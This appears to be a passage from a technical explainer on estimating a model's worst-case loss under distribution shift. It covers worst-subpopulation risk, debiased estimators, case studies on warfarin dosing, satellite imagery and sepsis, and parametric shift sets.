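where $(u)_+$ equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the threshold that separates the worst α share from the rest. In the example with α = 0.2, take η = 0.20. The two worst cells exceed it by 0.30 and 0.10, which comes to 0.04 when averaged over all ten cells. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.20, and adding η gives 0.40. A threshold of 0.10 would give 0.45 and one of 0.50 would give 0.50, but anything between 0.20 and 0.30 gives exactly 0.40.

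The same number also applies to future populations. If $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ with $a \ge \alpha$, then $aQ$ never exceeds $P$, so no value of Z is more than $1/a \le 1/\alpha$ times as common in Q as in P. Conversely, if Q never exceeds $P/\alpha$, then $(P - \alpha Q)/(1-\alpha)$ is never negative and sums to one, so it can serve as $Q'$ with $a = \alpha$. The shift set therefore contains exactly the distributions Q whose density ratio to the data, $dQ/dP$, is at most $1/\alpha$. In the example, 0.40 is the highest average loss in any future population where no cell has become more than five times as common as it is now.

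This reading assumes that μ(Z) stays the same, just as the worst-group bound assumed for each group. It also excludes values of Z that never occur in the data, because multiplying a frequency of zero by a finite factor still gives zero.

Every group that Z can define and that makes up at least α of the data has an average loss of at most $W_\alpha$. In the earlier example with two age groups and two dialects, Z = (age, dialect) gives a $W_{0.5}$ of 35%, the error rate of the worst intersections, without anyone having to list those intersections. Z can also include continuous attributes, such as prompt length, which don't need to be divided into bands.

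### The smallest share with an acceptable loss

Some evaluators will find it easier to name an acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ than a share. They can then report the smallest share at which the worst subpopulation is still acceptable,

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\},$$

which Li and colleagues call a *certificate of robustness*. A smaller value is better.

Let the acceptable loss in the ten-cell example be 0.25. The table shows that the answer lies between 0.4 and 0.5. In that range the worst subpopulation consists of the four worst cells and part of a cell with a loss of 0.10, so

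$$W_\alpha = \frac{0.11 + 0.10\,(\alpha - 0.4)}{\alpha},$$

which equals 0.25 at α = 0.07/0.15, or about 0.47. Every subpopulation with at least 47% of the data therefore has an average loss of 0.25 or less. Put in terms of the future, the average stays acceptable as long as no cell becomes more than about 2.1 times as common.

The certificate applies to averages, so some people can still get very bad results. For example, the cell with a loss of 0.50 belongs to many large subpopulations whose average loss is acceptable. Subpopulations smaller than the certified size of 0.47 can also pass, and most of them do in this example, because seven of the ten cells have a loss of 0.10 or less.

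The certificate is also sensitive to estimation error. If the whole curve of $W_\alpha$ were off by 0.02 in either direction, the certificate in the example could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.54. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the certificate's relative error. The bound has the average excess over the threshold, $\mathbb{E}[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+]$, in its denominator, so it is weakest when few inputs lie above the threshold or when they lie only just above it.

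### Estimating the tail from test data

With ten cells and plenty of data, an evaluator can simply average the losses in each cell. If Z includes age, location, prompt length and a dozen other attributes, almost every test example has its own value of Z. The test then supplies one loss for each value and never the expected loss μ(Z), which the evaluator has to predict. The procedure of Li and colleagues uses test examples that played no part in training the model:

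1. Divide the n examples at random into K folds, and set one aside as the main fold.
2. On the other folds, fit a function $\hat\mu$ that predicts the loss from Z by minimising the squared error. Any machine-learning method will do, and the team used boosted decision trees.
3. On the same folds, find the threshold $\hat q$ that $\hat\mu$ exceeds for a share α of the examples. The examples above it form the estimated tail. This step needs no labels, so an evaluator with a cheap supply of unlabelled inputs can use those.
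4. On the main fold, compute the formula for $W_\alpha$ with $\hat\mu$ in place of μ.
5. Add a correction, which is the average difference between the actual and the predicted loss in the tail.
6. Repeat with each fold as the main fold, and average the K results.

For a main fold with m examples, steps 4 and 5 give

$$\hat\omega = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i}(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i:\,\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q}\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

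Statisticians call the rotation in step 6 *cross-fitting*. Every example contributes to the final estimate, but no function is evaluated on the examples used to fit it.

Without the correction, this is a *plug-in* estimate, and errors in $\hat\mu$ affect it directly. Prediction methods tend to pull extreme values towards the average, which lowers the estimate. In the ten-cell example, if $\hat\mu$ predicts 0.40 for the worst cell and 0.24 for the second worst, whose true losses are 0.50 and 0.30, the plug-in estimate at α = 0.2 is 0.32 instead of 0.40. Noise raises the estimate, because the inputs selected for the tail tend to be those for which $\hat\mu$ happens to be too high. In the earlier case of 20 groups that all have a true error of 10%, if $\hat\mu$ is the error rate observed on 100 examples from each group, the plug-in estimate at α = 5% averages 15.9% because of the same winner's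 curse.

The correction fixes the estimate in both examples. In the ten-cell example, the actual losses exceed the predictions by 0.10 and 0.06, or 0.08 on average, which raises the estimate from 0.32 to 0.40. In the example with 20 groups, the selected group has an average error of 10% on the main fold, so the correction averages −5.9 points. The plug-in estimate is the mean *predicted* loss in the tail, and the correction replaces each prediction with the actual loss. The corrected estimate is therefore almost exactly the mean measured loss of the main-fold examples that $\hat\mu$ places in the worst α share.

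The fitted function therefore only determines which examples belong to the tail, and small errors in it have little effect on the estimate. If $\hat\mu$ is off by at most ε, only inputs within about ε of the threshold can land on the wrong side, and they have nearly the same loss as the inputs they displace. The resulting error is of order ε², compared with ε for the plug-in estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator *debiased*.

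Large mistakes in the ranking make the estimate too low. If $\hat\mu$ swaps the second-worst and third-worst cells, the estimated tail contains losses of 0.50 and 0.20, and the corrected estimate is 0.35. Apart from sampling noise, the corrected estimate cannot be too high, because the selected inputs are themselves a subpopulation of the required size. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves more generally, for the effects of a policy on different people, that the corrected estimate remains a valid one-sided bound even when the fitted function is wrong. A high corrected estimate is therefore good evidence that a failing subpopulation exists, but a low one could mean either that the model has no such subpopulation or that the ranking by $\hat\mu$ missed one.

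### How precise the estimate is

The 95% interval is $\hat\omega \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, with

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\operatorname{Var}\big((\hat\mu(Z)-\hat q)_+\big) + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat\tau(Z)(\ell - \hat\mu(Z))\big),$$

where $\hat\tau(Z)$ is 1/α in the estimated tail and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches 95% as the test set grows. The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ even if the error of $\hat\mu$ shrinks only slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$. The proof requires that the values of μ(Z) be spread out smoothly around the threshold, which rules out a Z with only a handful of cells.

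In effect, the estimate uses only αn measured losses. Suppose a model's error rate in the tail is 40% and the test set has 1,000 examples. At α = 20%, the tail contains 200 examples and the standard error is at least 3.5 percentage points. At α = 5%, it contains 50 and the standard error is at least 6.9 points.

Other results hold for any sample size. For losses between 0 and B, the error in each fold is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no more than

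$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\big[\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)\big]_+} + \lVert\bar\mu-\mu\rVert + C B\Big(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right).$$

Here Δ is the mean squared error in predicting the losses of the main fold, $\bar\mu$ is the best function that the chosen method could have produced, and C is a constant. The number of attributes does not appear in the formula, so Z can be a text or an image and $\hat\mu$ a large neural network, as long as it predicts well on new examples. But the last term shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. A companion bound shrinks faster with n, but it grows with the complexity of the family of functions that $\hat\mu$ is chosen from, and is too large to be useful for deep networks.

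All of these bounds contain the factor 1/α, so reducing α from 20% to 5% makes them four times as wide. Li and colleagues conjecture that this is a fundamental difficulty of small subpopulations. The bounds are more useful for understanding how errors grow than as error margins to report, because the theorem gives no value for C and nobody can observe the distance between $\bar\mu$ and μ.

Subbaswamy and colleagues had proposed an alternative estimator that also adds a correction but estimates the threshold separately and then treats it as fixed. Li and colleagues argue that this version is not properly debiased and that its proof contains errors. But Kallus also estimates the threshold separately, and proves that small errors in it have no first-order effect, because the formula for the tail average is flat around its best η, as it was between 0.20 and 0.30 in the ten-cell example. The same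 argument seems to cover Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator, in which case the dispute is mostly about the published proof.

### Warfarin doses

Warfarin is a common blood thinner, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues used the records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The models predicted the square root of the dose, and the loss was the squared error. Earlier research on these data had found that a plain linear model predicted at least as well on average as more complicated methods, but those methods could still predict better for some patients.

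The team compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) and two decision-tree methods, XGBoost and random forests. Z contained all the patient information given to the models, including demographic data, genetic markers, other medication and existing conditions. To choose a minimum share, the team looked at patients aged 50 or over in each racial group. The smallest of these groups made up 5% of the data, so a minimum share of 5% covers all of them.

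Linear regression did about as well as the other three models on the worst subpopulations of every size down to 5%, which is a good reason to prefer it as the simplest of the four. But on the worst 5%, all four had losses of up to six times their average. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error there was up to about two and a half times as large as usual.

The study doesn't establish why. Four quite different methods did about equally badly, so these patients' doses may depend on something nobody recorded. In that case the models' regret in the tail would be small, and a better algorithm would not help. Another possibility is that the dataset contains too few patients like them.

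### Satellite images

The second experiment tested more clearly whether the measure predicts anything. It used satellite images from WILDS, which show 62 categories of land and building use. Li and colleagues took models trained on images from before 2013, computed their worst-subpopulation loss on 11,483 other images from the same period, then tested them on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The loss was cross-entropy, and Z contained each image's longitude, latitude, cloud cover, region and year.

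Three of the four models had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth came from CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on this task from 19.3% to 70.2% but weakened its robustness. They therefore averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned versions, choosing the mixture so that its accuracy matched that of the other models. They also rescaled the averaged model's predicted probabilities to raise its mean loss from 1.6 to that of the DenseNet trained in the standard way.

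After these adjustments, the usual averages gave no reason to choose the CLIP model. Mean loss favoured the DenseNet trained with IRM, a method that looks for patterns that hold across different settings. The tail losses were very different. All three ImageNet models did substantially worse than the CLIP model, and the gap widened as α became smaller. The later images confirmed that the CLIP model was the best choice:

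| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Mean loss, earlier images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Africa accuracy, 2016–2018 | Africa loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, averaged weights | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

Africa was the worst region for every model. Two further comparisons, with weaker models, had the same outcome. At α = 10%, a CLIP mixture with 47% accuracy had a tail loss of 3.47, while a ResNet-18 with 48% accuracy had a tail loss of 5.05. On the later images, the mixture's accuracy was 45% and the ResNet-18's was 40%. Another mixture and a VGG-11 both had 51% accuracy, but their tail losses were 3.54 and 6.07. On the later images, the mixture's accuracy was 48% and the VGG-11's was 45%.

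This is encouraging, but every comparison is between a CLIP model and models pre-trained on ImageNet, so the results are closer to a single repeated success than to several independent ones. The formal guarantee does not explain the success, because the earlier data contains no images from 2016 to 2018 and the later images therefore lie outside the shift set.

Using cross-entropy as the loss also exaggerates the differences, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave all 62 categories the same probability would have a loss of ln 62, about 4.13, on every image. That is lower than the standard DenseNet's loss of 5.41 in Africa, even though the DenseNet classifies a third of those images correctly and guessing would get fewer than 2% right. The CLIP model's losses vary much less, possibly because the rescaling made its predictions less confident. Part of the gap in tail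 loss is therefore due to overconfidence. The gaps in accuracy, 3 to 5 points overall and 5 to 7 in Africa, are a better guide to what a user would notice.

The published curves are plug-in estimates averaged over two halves of the data, without the correction. Li and colleagues found that the fitted function underestimated the most extreme losses, more so for the ImageNet models, so the correction would probably have widened the gap.

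### Which attributes to include

An evaluator who leaves the wrong attribute out of Z can miss a failing subpopulation altogether.

For example, Kallus used data from a randomised experiment in France to estimate what would happen if public agencies took over a job counselling programme from private ones. On average, the change would raise the share of people who find work within six months by 1.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.35 to 2.8. When Z included all the recorded attributes, Kallus found at 90% confidence that a subpopulation with 56% of the job seekers would be worse off on average. The same data showed no significant harm when Z included only age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region.

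Too rich a Z causes the opposite problem. In the extreme case Z contains the input and its label, so that every example is its own cell. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the 0/1 loss of the worst α share is then

$$\min\{1,\ \text{average error}/\alpha\}.$$

Every classifier with an average error of 10% has a worst-10% loss of 100%, so the tail loss adds no information to the average error in this case.

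The result changes if a system's answers are random. Suppose five classifiers each get 10% of the examples wrong, and no two fail on the same example. A system that picks one of the five at random for each input still has an average error of 10%, but its expected loss on any single example is at most 0.2, so its worst-10% loss is only 0.2. Language models that sample their answers also have expected losses between 0 and 1 on many questions, so the tail of those losses can differ between two models with the same average.

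When the loss is continuous and Z includes the label, random error alone is enough to produce an apparently failing subpopulation. If a dosing model's errors are pure noise, normally distributed with the same variance for every patient, then no kind of patient is worse off than any other. Yet the 5% of predictions with the largest errors have a mean squared error 5.6 times the average. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) therefore defines subpopulations by the inputs alone, so that the tail contains cases with a high *expected* loss rather than cases that happened to go wrong. Its method was for training models, and Li and colleagues adapted the definition for evaluation. The warfarin study also defines subpopulations by the inputs alone, so this kind of noise cannot explain its sixfold figure unless the fitted function had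 learned some of it.

A recent test of language models has this weakness. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three language models judge each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. Their main measure is the mean harm score on each model's worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts. It ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B, while the mean over all prompts ranged from 0.16 to 2.15.

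The tail here consists of single prompts with one answer each. A prompt can be in the tail because the model handles that kind of request badly, or because one answer or one set of judgements was unusually harsh. Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, but their table supports this only modestly. The 11 models rank in the same order by the tail as by the mean, except that two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, change places. Fitting a function that predicts the harm score from the topic, the group mentioned and the form of the question would show whether models handle whole kinds of prompt badly.

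A label can still belong in Z if the mix of labels may change. In the satellite study, adding the land-use category to Z raised the tail losses sharply, because some categories are much harder than others. Restricting Z to region and year made the results less severe. Evaluators should include the category if they expect new construction to change what the images show, but may not need to if they expect the same buildings in new places. If they know that some variables will shift while others keep their usual pattern, they can hold the stable ones fixed, as Subbaswamy and colleagues do.

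Even a rich Z can leave out important variables. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting whether offenders will commit another crime from the type of their last one. People who committed the same type of crime may reoffend at different rates depending on income or neighbourhood, which may vary with race. If nobody recorded these variables, μ(Z) will change when the population does, and $W_\alpha$ can be too optimistic. Duchi and colleagues derive a larger worst-case loss for this case, but the evaluator has to assume how strong the effect of the unrecorded variables could be.

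### Which size to choose

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed the corrected estimator for medical and social experiments, and Li and colleagues later applied it to models. Jeong and Namkoong also give advice on choosing α. They recommend a smaller value when the sample does not represent the people whom the results will affect. The size of a known group of concern can guide the choice, and the bound then covers every other subpopulation of that size. They also suggest calculating the required sample size before the study begins, because small values need more data.

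If α is larger than a group's share, $W_\alpha$ gives no guarantee for that group. In the riddle test described earlier, each of the 62 communities supplied about 1.6% of the riddles. With α = 5%, a subpopulation must be at least as large as three communities combined, so $W_\alpha$ could be well below the error rate in the worst community. Setting α = 1.6% would cover every community, but the estimate would depend on about 100 riddles.

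A very small α also allows implausible shifts. At α = 1%, the shift set includes populations in which some kinds of input have become 100 times as common and nearly everything else has disappeared. Li and colleagues accept that the measure can be overly conservative, particularly when some values of Z resemble each other and would not shift independently. For instance, neighbouring towns are unlikely to change in opposite ways, but the worst subpopulation can include one town and leave out the next.

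Jeong and Namkoong, like Li and colleagues, suggest plotting $W_\alpha$ over a range of sizes, which avoids having to choose one. An evaluator who needs a single number can average the curve over several sizes. In the ten-cell example, weighting α = 1 and α = 0.2 equally gives (0.15 + 0.40)/2 = 0.275. This is the worst case over futures in which half the population stays the same and any subpopulation with at least a 20% share today replaces the other half.

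A risk measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions from finance, including that a model with a higher loss everywhere never gets a better score and that doubling every loss doubles the score. Li and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure that depends only on how the losses are distributed is the largest value in some collection of weighted averages of $W_\alpha$. Choosing between these measures therefore means choosing how much weight to put on subpopulations of each size.

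## Worst cases over specified kinds of shift

The worst-subpopulation loss allows any change in the mix of the chosen attributes, as long as no value becomes more than 1/α times as common. Evaluators often know more about what will change. For example, a hospital that adopts a diagnostic model may order more or fewer laboratory tests than the hospital that supplied the test data, while its patients have similar ages and diseases. The evaluator can use this knowledge by specifying which parts of the data may change.

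Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, work through a small simulated version of this problem. Half of the patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. Test results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. The model uses the result if there is one. It also uses the fact that a doctor did or did not order the test, because most tested patients are sick and most untested ones are healthy. It therefore calls every untested patient healthy, and calls a tested patient healthy only if the result is below about −1. Its error rates follow from this set-up:

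| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 7% | 100% |
| Healthy | 69% | 0% |

If doctors test a share s of the sick patients and a share h of the healthy ones, the overall error is

$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 0.93\,s + 0.69\,h).$$

With s = 0.73 and h = 0.27, this comes to 25%. The formula gives the error under any other testing policy, provided half of the patients are still sick and the test works as before.

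### Balls around the data distribution

The most general shift sets contain every distribution Q within some distance ρ of the data distribution P. Researchers call such a set a *ball* and ρ its radius. Many of them measure the distance by an *f-divergence*,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(dQ/dP)\big],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of ln(dQ/dP) under Q. The subpopulations of the previous section also form a ball. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that a minimum share of α corresponds to a limit of ln(1/α) on the logarithm of the density ratio, so a share of 20% is a radius of 1.61.

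It is hard to know which radius to choose. Suppose the evaluator of the diagnostic model lets the whole joint distribution of diseases, tests and results change. To raise a model's error rate from p to y, the distribution has to move by a KL divergence of at least

$$y\ln\frac{y}{p} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-p}.$$

Raising the error from 25% to 50% takes a radius of 0.14, and raising it to 100% takes 1.39. A doctor's knowledge of the next hospital would not help to decide whether it lies within 0.14 or 1.39. The formula also uses only the model's average error, so all models with an average error of 25% have the same worst case at any given radius.

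A *Wasserstein ball* contains every distribution Q within a set distance of P, where the distance depends on how much probability has to move to turn P into Q, and how far. A radius of 0.1 on the scale of the test results allows every result to move by 0.1, or 1% of them to move by 10. If the data also include age, the evaluator must decide how many years count as much as one unit on the test. Unlike f-divergence balls of finite radius, Wasserstein balls can include inputs that never occur in the data. But Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that Wasserstein balls are computationally difficult and often require restrictions on the loss or on how the movement of probability is measured. Li and colleagues complain that researchers chose both kinds of ball for mathematical convenience.

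Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing a radius, much as the certificate of robustness avoids choosing a share. The evaluator names a loss y that would be intolerable, and the *stability* of the model is the smallest KL divergence at which its average loss reaches y:

$$I_y = \inf_Q\{D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \ge y\} = \sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda \ell}]\big\}.$$

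The nearest bad distribution weights each example in proportion to $e^{\lambda\ell}$. If the intolerable error for the diagnostic model is 50%, each mistake gets three times the weight of a correct answer, and the stability is the 0.14 given above. People often use similar reasoning to defend the finding that smoking causes lung cancer, arguing that a hidden factor would have to be unrealistically strong to explain the data away.

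The result is still a KL divergence, so it is more useful for comparing two models than for judging one. Namkoong and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict who uses health care. Their accuracies were nearly the same on new data from 2015 but differed sharply in later years. In this problem and another about queues, the most stable designs kept performing well under real and simulated shifts.

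Stability is harder to estimate when the intolerable loss is far above the average. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the estimation error from $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ when the intolerable loss is at most twice the mean, but in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ when it is four times the mean, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the second case, halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples, rather than four times as many.

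### Holding some variables fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the variables into three sets. *Immutable* variables Z keep their distribution, *mutable* variables W may change their distribution given Z, and the remaining variables V depend on the others in the same way as before. (In the previous section, Z stood for the attributes that were allowed to change.) The data distribution then splits into

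$$P(V \mid W, Z)\;P(W \mid Z)\;P(Z),$$

and the evaluator replaces only the middle factor. In the diagnostic example, Z is the disease, W is the decision to test and V is the result. Someone evaluating a chatbot could similarly hold the mix of tasks fixed and let the language of the requests vary.

The worst case is again a subsample with a share α of the data, but it must contain the same share of every kind of case in Z. If h(W, Z) is the fraction of cases that the evaluator keeps and μ(W, Z) is their conditional loss, the worst-case loss is

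$$R_\alpha = \sup_h \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\mid Z] = \alpha .$$

If the shift isn't limited to specified features, the worst subsample can also differ from the full data in its patient population. Subbaswamy and colleagues show this for a real diagnostic model, using subsamples of 60% of the data. The worst subsample had a very different age distribution from the full data when all the features could shift, but the same age distribution when only test orders could shift.

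The constraint still allows some implausible shifts. In the diagnostic example, suppose the share is 20%, so the evaluator must keep 20% of the healthy patients and 20% of the sick ones. The model does worst on healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. Doctors tested 27% of the healthy patients and did not test 27% of the sick ones, so there are enough of both to fill the subsample. In the worst 20% conditional subpopulation, therefore, every healthy patient gets a test and no sick patient does. The same happens for any share below 27%.

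| Share α | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 73% | 25% |
| 80% | 34% | 66% | 31% |
| 50% | 54% | 46% | 47% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 85% |

Even if the worst subsample's share is 50%, which sounds moderate, doctors in it would test healthy people more often than sick ones. Thams and colleagues use this example to argue that an evaluator cannot judge whether a shift is plausible from its share alone. But an evaluator can easily spot the problem if the report includes the testing rates in the worst subsample along with the loss.

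If doctors consider a patient's age when they order tests but Z includes only the disease, reweighting the data will change the mix of ages, which a new testing policy could not do. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore advise including in Z whatever influenced the decision. They prove that a shift in W then has the same effect as a real change of policy, as long as no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome.

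One test of the measure used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for evaluation. Age, sex and sepsis status stayed fixed, while test orders could vary. At this hospital 11% of patients had the relevant blood test, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network. The worst subsample matched that 23% rate when its share of the data was 39%, and the model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

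This is a useful check, but it covers only one pair of hospitals, and accuracy is a poor measure for a disease that affects 2.1% of patients. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time. It would also appear perfectly stable, because every subsample has the same share of patients with sepsis. The composition of the worst subsamples was more informative. As these subsamples became smaller, test orders became less correlated with sepsis, which suggests that the model would do worst at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

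### The dispute over the estimator

For each value of Z, the worst subsample contains the cases with the highest conditional loss. The threshold η from the previous section therefore becomes a function of Z, and the worst-case loss equals

$$R_\alpha = \min_{\eta(\cdot)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(Z) + \frac1\alpha\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+\Big].$$

Subbaswamy and colleagues fit $\hat\mu$ and then $\hat\eta$ on some folds of the data, and on the remaining fold they average

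$$\hat\eta + \frac1\alpha(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ + \frac1\alpha\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\ell-\hat\mu).$$

The last term is the same kind of debiasing correction as before.

Li and colleagues argue that this estimator is not debiased, because it corrects for errors in μ but not in the separately fitted η. They also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of a maximum or minimum, when the expression contains neither. Both teams cite Jeong and Namkoong as a source of their approach.

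The criterion is *Neyman orthogonality*. According to *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), it requires the derivative with respect to the separately fitted quantities to be zero at their true values. Small errors in those quantities then have only a second-order effect on the result.

One can check this directly. Suppose μ is right and η is off by a small amount r g(Z). The correction term averages zero, because μ is the mean of ℓ. The derivative of the rest at r = 0 is

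$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g(Z)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\big(\mu(W,Z) > \eta(Z)\mid Z\big)\Big)\Big].$$

For each Z, μ exceeds the true η(Z) in exactly a share α of the cases, so the bracket is zero and so is the derivative. The derivative in μ is also zero, because a small increase in the predicted loss raises the second term and lowers the correction by the same amount.

For example, suppose there are no fixed variables, μ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and α = 0.2. The true threshold is then 0.8 and the tail loss is 0.9. Using a threshold of 0.9 gives an estimated tail loss of 0.925, and using 0.85 gives 0.906, so halving the error in the threshold cuts the error in the estimate to a quarter.

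The main objection therefore fails when the conditional losses are smoothly spread. Li and colleagues seem to be right that Danskin's theorem was the wrong one to cite, but ordinary differentiation gives the result required for the proof. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The objection is stronger when W is a yes-or-no variable, as it is for test orders. Among the healthy patients in the diagnostic example, the conditional loss is either 0.69 or 0. At a share of 20%, the true threshold η is 0.69, and the formula has a sharp corner there instead of a flat bottom. A threshold 0.05 too high raises the result by 0.05, and one 0.05 too low raises it by 0.017, so errors in η have a first-order effect.

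Subbaswamy and colleagues recognise that their theorem excludes this case, so they add a little random noise to the predicted losses. This changes the true worst-case loss by no more than the largest noise value, which was 0.00001 in the sepsis test. The noise smooths the corner only over a range as narrow as the noise itself, and a fitted threshold will rarely be that accurate. If the predicted losses are right, the remaining bias can only make the model look worse than it is.

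### Writing the shift as a parameter

A conditional subpopulation has one setting, its share, and the evaluator cannot choose the direction of the shift. Thams and colleagues instead write the shift as a formula with a parameter δ. In the diagnostic example they change the *log-odds* of a test, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

$$\operatorname{logit} P_\delta(O=1\mid Y) = \operatorname{logit} P(O=1\mid Y) + \delta_0 + \delta_1 Y .$$

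Here O = 1 means a doctor ordered the test, and Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. At δ = 0 nothing changes. Changing δ₀ makes testing more or less common for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for sick patients.

Log-odds put common and rare events on a comparable scale. Adding 10 percentage points to a probability of 60% may be realistic, but adding them to a probability of 0.01% is not. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the 60% to 80% and the 0.01% to 0.027%. Each value of a uniform shift such as δ₀ also corresponds to exactly one overall testing rate, so an evaluator can specify a fall in testing from 20% to 15% of patients and solve for δ₀.

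The same approach works for any yes-or-no or categorical variable, and for variables with normal, Poisson or other exponential-family distributions. Several variables can shift at once, such as testing rates and average age.

Thams and colleagues suggest setting the limits on δ together with medical experts. The evaluator finds the worst shift within the current limits, shows the experts what it would mean in practice, and tightens the limits if they consider it unrealistic. In the example, this takes three rounds:

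| Limits on the shift | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | 11% | 49% | 31% |

The error in the first row was 84% in the simulation. The last set includes only changes that affect all patients in a similar way and lower the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points. Its worst-case error is 31%. The 80% conditional subpopulation has the same worst-case error, but it comes from a different shift, in which doctors test more healthy people and fewer sick ones.

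Thams and colleagues show the experts the loss together with the shift, so people who want a model approved may find a shift implausible because its loss is high. Agreeing on the limits before anyone sees the losses would be safer. Tight limits can also leave out real possibilities. For example, a hospital that tests everyone lies outside the last set, and the model's error there would be 38%.

### Reweighting and approximation

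The evaluator has no data from the shifted distribution, but can estimate its loss by *importance weighting*. Each test example gets a weight equal to its density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_\delta(i)\,\ell_i, \qquad w_\delta = \frac{P_\delta}{P}.$$

With δ₀ = −1.05, the share of sick patients without a test rises from 27% to 51%, so each untested sick patient counts 1.9 times. Tested healthy patients become rarer, so each counts 0.42 times. The weighted error is 31%, as shown in the table.

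The weights are moderate here because testing is a yes-or-no variable and neither value is rare. For continuous variables, they can become so large that a few examples determine the estimate. Thams and colleagues calculate the variance of the weighted estimate from n examples of a standard normal variable whose mean shifts, using the variable itself as the loss. The variance is about 13/n for a shift of one standard deviation, 924/n for two, and 300,000/n for three.

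Their alternative is a second-order approximation around the observed data,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top G + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where G contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0 and H contains its curvatures. Both can be estimated from the original data without any density ratios. For a uniform change in testing they are

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell, O\mid Y)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(\ell, (O-\mathbb{E}[O\mid Y])^2\mid Y\big)\big].$$

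To estimate G, the evaluator fits one model that predicts the loss from Y and another that predicts testing from Y. The evaluator then multiplies the two prediction errors for each patient and averages the products. A positive slope means the loss tends to be higher for tested patients than for untested ones with the same disease, so more testing would raise the average loss. In the normal example, the variance of this estimate is 81/n for a shift of two standard deviations and 350/n for three, far below the variance from reweighting.

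However, the approximation's bias grows with the shift. For the diagnostic model, the approximate error is 0.252 − 0.024δ₀ + 0.037δ₀². At δ₀ = −1.05 this gives 32%, close to the true 31%. At −2 it gives 45%, compared with a true error of 39%. At −4 it gives 94%, but the true error is 48% and would stay below 50% however far testing fell.

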